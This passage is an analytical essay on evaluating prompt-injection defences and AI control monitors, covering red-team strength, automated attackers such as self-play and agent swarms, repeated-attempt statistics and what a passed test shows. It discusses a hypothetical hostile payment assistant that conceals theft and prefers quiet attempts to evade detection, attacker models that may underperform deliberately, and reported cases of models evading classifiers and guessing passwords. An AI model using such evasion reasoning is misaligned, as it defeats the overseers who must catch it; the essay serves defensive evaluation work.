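Evaluators could test the combined case by running four versions of each scenario, pairing an honest or hostile assistant with clean or doctored invoices. Suppose the attack success rate were 5% with only the invoices doctored, 10% with only the assistant hostile, and 60% with both. Neither field's usual test would reveal the 60%. A single red team should write the invoices and control the assistant, since an invoice written by an injection team to fool an honest assistant may have no effect on the monitor.

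### What is left to trust

No safeguard can work if the attacker controls every part of it. A firm that trusted nothing, including the model, the documents and the monitor, would have to stop using the assistant.

Neither field assumes this. PARALLAX trusts the program that checks and carries out actions, and its threat model excludes attackers who tamper with that program or the computer it runs on. Fokou accepts that the whole design fails if the program is compromised. Operating systems also depend on a trusted core, and people still use them for important work.

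Choosing which parts of the system to trust matters more than how suspicious the defence is overall. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites three requirements that James Anderson set in 1972 for software that controls access: every request must go through it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. The bank's supplier check could meet all three. A language model used as the planner meets none of them well, since no one can yet verify what it will do. A long list of exceptions written by another model isn't much better.

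Someone also has to maintain each trusted part. If the hostile assistant writes software for the firm as well as paying invoices, it might also update the supplier check. The firm would then need a person, or a tool the assistant can't influence, to review those changes. A test report could list every part the test trusted and who can change it, so that the firm notices when the assistant gains access to one of them.

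## How strong the test attacker is

A red team may fail to get a payment past the firm's safeguards because the safeguards are good or because the red team is unskilled. The failure is evidence of safety only if the red team is at least as capable as whoever will attack the real system.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Call the firm's detector sound if it would withstand its real attackers, and weak if it wouldn't. After a failed attack,

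$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{fail})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{weak})}$$

Suppose the firm gives the detector a 50% chance of being sound, and every red team would fail against a sound detector. If a beginner would fail against a weak detector 90% of the time, the beginner's failure raises the firm's confidence from 50% to only 53%. An expert's failure would raise it to 95% if the expert would fail against a weak detector 5% of the time. The firm therefore needs to estimate how often this red team fails against weak defences, and it can do that only from the team's results against other targets.

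### People and search programs

Nasr and colleagues write that, in research on image classifiers, simple algorithms that needed little compute broke defences far more reliably than any person could. But with language models, at least in 2025, skilled people regularly succeeded by trial and error where automated attacks had failed.

The paper compares its human contestants with its search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

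This makes people look stronger than most of them were individually. Hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, while the search attack had only one run. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would improve its results significantly. If its failures were entirely due to chance, a second run would raise its success rate from 69% to about 90%, but some scenarios are probably harder than others. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

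The relevant human figure depends on who can reach the assistant. If it reads email from anybody, many people could attack it, so the 100% figure for all contestants together is the one to use. If only a few known business partners can send it documents, the results of individual contestants are a better guide.

Programs have their own weaknesses as test attackers. The reinforcement-learning attack on DataSentinel began with simple attempts that all failed, then found a few that partly worked and improved quickly. A tester who stopped it early would have reported that the defence was strong. A program can also find ways to raise its score that reveal nothing about the defence. Against StruQ, the same kind of attacker learned to do this by repeating a string many times, which exploited a known quirk of language models.

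### What 272,000 attempts measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The attackers could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. They also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its reply.

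The human attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look much less secure when the results are counted by scenario, since at least one person beat Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

The success rates per attempt mostly reflect the typical contestant. Anyone could enter, skill varied widely, and a few people probably influenced the results disproportionately. The rates are more useful for comparing models, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

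The researchers also measured the strength of individual attacks by rerunning 2,679 successful ones from the competition on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, notes the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

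A tester who collects attacks on a model that is easy to attack should therefore expect them to fail on a robust one, and should learn little from that failure. It would be better to develop the attacks on the most robust model available and then try them on the system being tested.

### An attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained specifically to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method, self-play, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models train against each other. Each round has the following steps:

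1. The software picks a defender, an ordinary task and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak a password. It also picks one place where the attacker may write, such as a search result or the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises the draft.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.
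4. The defender reads the planted text and continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the task. Training then adjusts both models.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent products.

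OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by running it on a copy of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The two comparisons probably count human success differently, so this may not reverse the 2025 result. In the original competition, contestants together beat every model in at least 35% of scenarios. The 13% is therefore probably an average over individual human attacks, whereas the 100% in the earlier study counts a scenario if anyone succeeded. GPT-Red is clearly a much stronger attacker than a typical contestant, but it is less clear whether it is stronger than several hundred contestants together. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

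The special training was only part of the attacker's strength. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. In another experiment, an attacker that repeatedly revised its draft did better than one that made the same number of separate attempts. A test report that names the attacking model but doesn't describe its tools therefore leaves out much of what makes the attacker strong.

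A test with only easy tasks can make a stronger and a weaker attacker look about equal. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that manages a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another expensive item to sell for $0.50, and cancel a customer's order.

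OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red now succeeds in fewer than 4% of attempts against the new model. It succeeds in 0.05% of its direct injections, where the attack arrives in a user's message. Because of that training, GPT-Red's low success rates are weaker evidence of how often other attackers would succeed.

Wallace and colleagues partly allowed for this by keeping some tasks and the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks out of the training. In the tests that used them, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, although scoring errors make a perfect result impossible in some of these tests. The attacks were unusually strong, so this range may understate how well the model resists most outside attackers. It is still more informative about unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% figure.

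### Swarms of attacking agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of the human-written attacks from the Gray Swan competition. It describes human red-teaming there as close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish good defences from better ones. However, this is a static result from replaying old attacks, and people might do better if they attacked the new models afresh.

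The Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether prompt injection was close to solved. They built 100 scenarios in which a model has tools from two unrelated areas and the user's request needs tools from only one. The attacker can add text to the last tool result, and succeeds if the model's next turn calls a particular tool from the other area with the right details. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record blood-pressure readings.

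The target actions are deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to send money to a stranger only because it recognises the theft, and would still obey a less suspicious planted instruction. A request to record a blood-pressure reading does not look suspicious, so the test measures whether the model keeps to its user's instructions. Kurakin and colleagues add that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into something harmful. Their results are still not estimates of how often an attempted theft would succeed.

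The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with its own strategy, which its agents may abandon. An agent can test a piece of text on the target, see the score and look up the best attempts so far. It can also post notes, which its partner reads in full and the other teams read in summary. Each agent gets 20 tests, or 320 for the whole swarm, and the search stops at the first success.

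The researchers ran the swarm on four Gemini models of increasing general capability. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | 3.7 Flash attacking, 150 queries | 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
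| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target. It resisted attack in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget. No other model resisted in more than 10% of scenarios at the full budget.

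The three weaker attackers, all Flash models, never beat it. After 100 failures in 100 scenarios, a standard statistical calculation would put an attacker's true success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The stronger attacker then succeeded in 13 of the same 100 scenarios. The calculation is correct for the attacker that was used, but testing that attacker in more scenarios would not have revealed what a better one could do.

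Most of the drop in resistance came with the strongest attacker, Argon. Averaged over the seven targets, resistance was 42.1% against each of the two weakest attackers, 38.7% against the third and 23.1% against Argon. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's agents looked at the shared list of best attempts more often, which helped them converge on promising ideas sooner. The agents were also better at wording attacks so that they didn't seem suspicious.

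The researchers think that models that are better at hacking in general are also better at prompt injection. Argon scored 87% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while four other attackers scored between 22% and 54%. The sample is small, and the relationship depends heavily on Argon. GLM-5.3 did no better than Kimi K3 at attacking Argon, despite a much higher ExploitBench score. Both succeeded in about 3% of scenarios, so models that anyone can download could already beat the most resistant target occasionally.

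Even the strongest attacker in the table could have been stronger. In the main runs, the agents couldn't save a strategy that had worked in one scenario for use in the next. When Argon's agents started with no strategies but could save new ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when they couldn't. Kurakin and colleagues don't report this test with Argon as the target, so Argon's 87% and 66% may be too high.

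Real products may be harder to attack than the models in the table, because the researchers switched off the defences that Gemini has outside the model. In a small comparison on AgentDojo with those defences on, a version of the swarm running on GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an open-source attack beat it in 2. The researchers chose that attack because it was the only open-source adaptive attacker they could reproduce. Other researchers usually keep their code or attacking models private for fear of misuse, which makes it hard to compare attackers' strength across studies.

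### Thousands of attacks and a few ideas

A red team can look strong because it produces many working attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks is also a better one. It compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that train a language model to write injections, by having both attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

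The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection to resist injections, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was weaker. The most successful attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once either method finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in different words, so the model being trained sees thousands of versions of a few ideas. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, they found that both collections soon stopped gaining new techniques, even though they continued to grow. Both methods include a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that RL-Hammer's developers had seen attackers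 game rewards for diversity, and treats the variety of techniques as something a test should report.

The evidence is weaker than the main comparison suggests. The researchers repeated it with a second model and a second way of training, making four comparisons. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of them, but two of those gaps were only one or two tasks out of 40. In the fourth, it did better by one task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the 40 tasks were known weak spots and that nobody has checked the automatic measure of variety against human judgement. The study shows that a larger collection can be worse for training, but not how often this happens.

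Repetition is a problem for testing as well as training, because a thousand failed attacks that all use the same trick mainly show that this trick doesn't work. Human competitions also produce repeated attacks. The largest group of near-identical attacks in the Gray Swan competition worked in 21 of 41 scenarios, and one person had submitted all of them. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses gave them an incentive to try others.

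Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques a test covered. That number would be useful if the tester decided what counts as a distinct technique before the attacks began. Otherwise, the tester could easily count small variations as new techniques.

### Standing in for a stronger model

Control evaluators have a harder problem, because the attacker they care about may not exist yet. A developer may want to know whether today's monitor would stop next year's assistant. That assistant could be better than the current red team at finding gaps in the monitor, and many copies of it could run at once. Hundreds of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated with each other. One person playing one assistant could easily miss gaps that such a group would find.

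The most capable current model is the obvious substitute for a future one, but it may refuse to play the attacker, as all three models did in Fokou's preliminary runs. If it refuses openly, the tester at least knows that the result doesn't count. Wallace and colleagues used "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, as attackers in some smaller experiments.

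A model that attacks badly while appearing to try is harder to notice. The cause may be innocent, such as safety training that makes the model half-hearted about causing harm, or an unfamiliar task. But a control evaluation assumes that the model is hostile, and a hostile model would have a reason to attack badly, because that would make its future safeguards look strong. A tester who assumes that the model will steal when it pays invoices can't consistently assume that it will make an honest effort when asked to play the attacker.

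Injection researchers can usually ignore this difficulty, since they have no particular reason to suspect that the attacking model would sabotage the test. Argon might in principle have held back when it attacked another copy of itself, but it was the most successful attacker in the study.

A control tester could check the attacker's effort by adding a known weakness to a copy of the monitor and seeing whether the attacker finds it. If a model that is good at similar work misses an obvious weakness, the tester shouldn't treat its other failures as evidence that the monitor is secure. The check isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise that the tester planted the weakness. Testers should therefore also use attackers with less reason to hold back, such as people who earn a prize for each success or models trained to attack.

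### Competitions, curves and margins

An open competition would help evaluators of AI control find better attackers than a developer is likely to employ. Contestants could play the assistant against a stand-in monitor. The organisers should report the number of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, as well as the average result, because the strongest contestants are probably the best substitute for a capable future model.

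The Gray Swan competition is a good example of how to limit who sees the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full collection to the UK and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had failed against every closed model.

Control evaluators could also copy the swarm study's table of attackers by having several models of increasing capability play the assistant against the same monitor, then plotting how often each one succeeds. A flat line at zero would not be reassuring by itself, because Argon's results were also flat at zero until the last attacker. The same attackers' results against Gemini 3.8 Flash are more informative, since its resistance fell from 73% to 34% when Argon took over the attack. A control team could get similar information by testing deliberately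 weakened versions of its monitor alongside the real one. If a new attacker does far better than earlier ones against the weakened versions, the team should expect trouble with the full monitor, even if no attack has got past it yet.

Injection researchers, in turn, could leave an explicit margin for stronger attackers, as control evaluators have to when they plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. If the firm can tolerate a detector that fails in 5% of scenarios, and today's best test attacker succeeds in 1%, the detector passes. But Argon lost 13 percentage points when a stronger model replaced the attacker, and the firm may still want to use the detector when such a model appears.

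Developers can estimate the margin by giving today's attacker an advantage that real outsiders don't have. When agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's normally hidden reasoning, they succeeded in 8% of scenarios instead of none. Agents running on Argon itself succeeded in 13% without seeing it. The extra access therefore had some of the effect of a more capable attacker, though it might not for other defences. Developers could find out by recording such an estimate for each defence and comparing it with the result against the next generation of attackers.

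## How many attempts the attacker gets and what detection costs

A weak attacker who fails on the first attempt may still succeed on the fiftieth. If a doctored invoice fails, the outsider can usually send another from a new address. A hostile assistant has more to lose, because if the firm catches it misdirecting a payment, the firm may never let it handle another.

### Success within k attempts

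Suppose each doctored invoice has probability p of getting the outsider paid. The outsider succeeds within k attempts if at least one of the first k works. It is easiest to start from the chance that they all fail. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

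$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fall below the values this formula gives as the number of attempts increases. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes the figures from a chart in the launch announcement.

| Attempts | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
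| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The figures come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that Gray Swan built from expert red-teamers' attacks, keeping those that worked on several models. Anthropic describes the benchmark in the Opus 4.5 system card, its published report on the model's tests. ART also contains attacks that a user types directly, so the figures may cover more than planted instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* attributes the figures to coding tests, but the card's coding results are much lower, at 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200 with extended thinking.

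The formula predicts near-certain success at a hundred attempts, but the attacks failed more than a third of the time. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would explain this. Suppose that no attack ever works on Opus 4.5 in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred, which is very close to the measured figures. The attacker succeeds early in most of the vulnerable scenarios, and further attempts don't help in the remaining 37%. More generally, if p varies between scenarios, the true average success rate is never higher than the rate the formula gives for the average p.

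Similar attempts would have similar effects. If ten invoices use the same trick and the assistant has learned to ignore it, the last nine add very little to the attacker's chance of success. They may add something, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had beaten, many failed the second time.

The three Opus figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to a defender. Someone with a new idea might succeed in many of the remaining scenarios if the attacks were merely repetitive, but would gain little if those scenarios are hard for every attack.

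An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios, and the attackers changed their approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Even with p at 1%, the formula gives only 14% after 15 rounds, so some of the increase probably came from learning. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario. The target models treated each round as a new conversation, so they could not use earlier attempts to detect a persistent attacker.

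### Figures from later system cards

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has enough detail to repeat the comparison on four tests. The table shows the results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
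| Using a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Web browsing | 3.70% | 10 per scenario | 31% | 9% (11 of 129 scenarios) |

The computer-use result is the clearest case of unequal difficulty between scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attempts in that scenario succeeded roughly 7.5% of the time, so the overall average of 0.54% does not match the success rate in any scenario.

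The low figures in the first row come from 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan and its partners selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic replayed these on Opus 5, so 2.0% is the risk from someone who tries fifteen old attacks, not from someone who studies the new model. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within fifteen attempts and 3.1% of the time at one attempt, which is higher than Opus 5's rate within fifteen.

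For coding and computer use, Anthropic ran Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, which makes it a harder test than replaying old attacks, but it had not practised against Opus 5.

Comparing results from different system cards can be badly misleading because Gray Swan keeps improving Shade. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 10.0% of coding scenarios and against Opus 5 in 32.5%, but the two models probably faced different versions of Shade, so the figures don't show that Opus 5 is more vulnerable. The Opus 5 card tests several models together, and in it the previous Opus model did worse than Opus 5, with attacks succeeding in 57.5% of coding scenarios.

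The type of task also matters. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it used a graphical interface, attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

The denominator of the success rate can also vary between tests. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks the agent encountered, which excludes planted text on pages the agent never opened. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score against known attacks instead of a success rate. A firm can't use that score to work out what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

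In January 2025, the US institute now called CAISI published a post on improving tests of agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection. CAISI later summarised the point as tests needing to keep changing as attackers do. This makes progress harder to track over several years, because results are comparable only if the test stays the same. Developers could keep tests current and still track progress by running each new model against both last year's attacker and the current one.

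### When a failure can end the attack

The attackers in these tests could fail as often as their budget allowed without consequences. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that this is generous to the attacker, because repeated attempts make detection more likely in practice.

Suppose that each time a hostile assistant tries to misdirect a payment, it succeeds unseen with probability s and the firm catches it with probability c. Otherwise nothing happens and it can try again. If it is caught, the firm withdraws it. Let H be the probability that the assistant does harm before the firm catches it. Either the first attempt succeeds, or nothing happens and the assistant is back where it started:

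$$H = s + (1-s-c)H \quad\Rightarrow\quad H=\frac{s}{s+c}$$

With s = 1% and c = 20%, H is about 5%. If the attacker had the same 1% chance per attempt but could make a hundred attempts with no consequences for failing, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the assistant can make at most k attempts, the probability is

$$H_k=\frac{s}{s+c}\Big(1-(1-s-c)^k\Big)$$

When c is zero, this is the earlier formula for repeated attempts. When c is positive, H_k levels off at s/(s+c) as the assistant makes more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* objects that a defence reduces incidents but doesn't bound them if its chance of failing approaches certainty with repeated attempts. Reliable detection does bound them, even if the assistant could eventually find an attack that works.

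The bound depends on the ratio of s to c, so a patient attacker would prefer quiet attempts to bold ones. Suppose a bold attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding unseen and a 50% chance of being caught, while a quiet attempt has a 1% chance of each. If the assistant can try only once, the bold attempt is better for it. If it can keep trying, its chance of doing harm before the firm catches it is 17% with bold attempts and 50% with quiet ones. A red team scored only on its success rate per attempt would choose the bold method and miss the more dangerous one.

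Unequal difficulty also makes a hostile assistant more dangerous than the averages suggest. Suppose the assistant handles ten kinds of payment. In nine of them, its attacks never succeed and are caught 20% of the time. In the tenth, they succeed undetected 10% of the time and are caught 5% of the time. The averages are s = 1% and c = 18.5%, which give H of about 5%. But the assistant can behave honestly until it gets a payment of the tenth kind, where H is 67%. An outsider who doesn't know which kind is vulnerable would waste many attempts on the others.

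### Catching an agent without stopping it

The formula assumes that detection ends the attack, so c should include only detections that someone acts on. If staff follow up only one alert in ten, c falls from 20% to 2% and H rises from 5% to 33%. Staff may have a good reason to ignore alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of a thousand honest payments a week, the firm gets ten false alarms a week and can't withdraw the assistant after each one.

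Even a correct alert doesn't always lead to withdrawal. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of early versions of Opus 5 and found that the model had tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. One early version guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. Anthropic published these findings in the system card and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, since the model's attempts to get around restrictions were in pursuit of some version of what a user had asked for. But anyone whose safety case relies on withdrawal should state in advance what would trigger it and who would decide.

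Detection must also come early enough. Anthropic found these attempts with offline monitoring, which doesn't operate in real time. If the firm discovers a wrong payment a day later, it can stop the next one but may be unable to recover the first. For harm that can't be undone, s should include attempts the firm notices too late.

Many copies of the assistant may also run at once. Suppose a hundred copies each make one attempt before the firm can react, with s = 1% and c = 20% as before. About twenty are caught, but the chance that at least one succeeds unseen is 63%, the same as for a hundred attempts without consequences. Copies of the same model may make similar choices, so their attempts are probably not independent and the true chance could be lower. Roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, so the danger of simultaneous attempts is real. The formula applies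 only if one detection quickly stops every copy.

### What an outsider loses by being caught

A firm can block an outsider too, but an attacker loses little when an email address is blocked and loses more when the method stops working. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its browser agent to resist attacks that another model finds, as it later did with GPT-Red. OpenAI also looks for real attacks across its products, imitates them in its own tests and improves its safeguards in response. If OpenAI finds an outsider's text, that method may therefore stop working against every customer.

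The number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on how fast the developer responds. For example, if an outsider makes ten different attempts a day until a repair stops them all, Opus 4.5's results imply a success rate of 33.6% with a one-day repair and 63.0% with a ten-day repair. Faster repairs help, but in this example the one-day rate is already more than half the ten-day rate.

An outsider who first practises on a copy of the assistant can fail there without alerting anyone, so a test report should count practice attempts separately from attempts on the live system.

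Publishing injected text widely can have the same effect as running many copies of a hostile assistant. Anthropic points out that a single instruction planted on a public webpage can reach every agent that reads the page. If a thousand agents read it before anyone notices, an outside attacker has made a thousand attempts, and blocking the page afterwards can't undo the ones that worked.

### Harm that the user doesn't notice

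The competition that Gray Swan reported in March 2026 added a condition that suits both fields. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary code to check the action and a language model to score the reply from 0 to 10. The reply had to score above 7 on concealment and on any other criteria for that scenario, such as misleading the user about what the agent had done. In seven of the 41 scenarios, they checked only the action.

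This condition changed the results considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also passed the check in only about 53% of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed about 24% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reply gave the attack away or failed another criterion.

Control evaluators have good reason to make the same distinction, because a hostile assistant that gets caught can't try again. But a reply that hides the theft from the employee may not hide it from a monitor that reads every tool call. Dziemian and colleagues judged the reply because users rarely inspect a long record of an agent's actions. Control evaluators should instead check whether any person or monitor responsible for catching the assistant detected the theft in time to act.

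Concealment matters less when harm is irreversible. If an assistant sends £50,000 to a stranger and then admits it, the money is still lost. The 16% figure is more relevant to that kind of harm, and the success rate with concealment to thefts that depend on nobody noticing. Testers can easily report both.

### What each test could record

Control evaluators could plot success against the number of attempts, as injection researchers already do. For every attempt, the red team would record whether it caused harm and whether anyone caught it in time to stop the next one. The team could continue after being caught, since this is only a test, and the evaluators could then calculate what would have happened if the firm had withdrawn the assistant. They should do this separately for each scenario, because a patient assistant would wait for the scenario where s is highest relative to c. If people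 made only a few dozen attempts, the estimates for each scenario would be rough. Automated red teams could make many more attempts, but they might be worse at judging when to wait.

Injection researchers could report how many warnings the defender received before the first successful attack. In the Opus 5 coding test, adding detectors reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4 out of 40, but Anthropic's table doesn't show how many of the failed attempts those detectors flagged. A firm that blocks a sender after three warnings might well have stopped the attack if the detectors flagged fifty attempts before one got through, but it would have had no reason to block anyone if they flagged none.

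## What a passed test allows one to claim

Suppose a red team spends a month attacking the firm's invoice assistant and never gets a payment to the wrong account. The firm might draw any of these conclusions:

- none of the attacks that the red team tried worked;
- no attacker within certain stated limits would succeed;
- the risk of using the assistant is acceptably low.

A passed test by itself shows only that the defence withstood the attacks the red team tried. Further premises are needed to claim that no attacker within the stated limits would succeed, or that the risk is acceptable, and neither of these claims implies the other. The risk might be acceptable even though a determined attacker within those limits could succeed, for instance if the bank can recall the payment. It might also be too high even though no attacker within the limits would succeed, for instance if the limits describe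 amateurs but the firm attracts professional attackers.

LaunchSafe tested Progent and reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the defence held. The report's limitations section explains that this means it "held against this test".

### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

If a payment was really misdirected and the attacker kept to the rules, that one payment proves that the safeguards have a weakness and refutes the claim that no attacker within the stated limits would succeed. It doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on how many people could repeat the attack and how much they would gain.

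A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical test can at most fail to prove a defence broken. They regard surviving strong automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

A firm whose defence survives a red team's attacks can't claim an upper limit on the risk unless it also assumes something about real attackers, usually that they are no more capable than the red team.

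For some safeguards, a firm can argue from the code instead of from test results. A programmer who reads the code for the supplier list can see that no wording in an invoice will get an unlisted account paid, provided that the software works as written and nobody has tampered with the list. This conclusion covers even invoices that no red team has thought of. CaMeL's guarantees are similar, although some of them hold only if the planner is honest. A firm can't argue this way about a detector, because nobody can work out from its weights what it will do with every possible invoice.

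### How much zero successes rule out

Suppose the red team tried 129 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, and failed in all of them. Let p be the attack's true success rate over all scenarios of this kind. If the testers drew n scenarios at random, the chance that the attack fails in every one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such an unbroken run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

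$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With n = 129, the limit is about 3/129, or 2.3%. That may still be too high, because if the firm received 200 such attacks a year and 2.3% of them worked, it would lose money four or five times a year. The testers would need about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

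Trying ten attacks in each of the 129 scenarios provides less evidence than testing 1,290 scenarios, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in Anthropic's computer-use test.

The 2.3% also applies only to further draws from the same attacks and the same kinds of scenario. A new attacker is not such a draw. Let q be the share of future attacks that use a method the red team didn't have, and r the success rate of those attacks. Then, if the limit holds for the familiar attacks,

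$$\text{success rate per attack} \;\le\; (1-q)\times 2.3\% \;+\; q\,r$$

If a tenth of future attacks use a new method that works 90% of the time, the right-hand side is about 11%. Testing ten times as many scenarios with the old attacks would reduce it only to about 9%, because the extra tests don't measure q or r. A new attack method ended Gemini 4 Argon's perfect record in the swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues.

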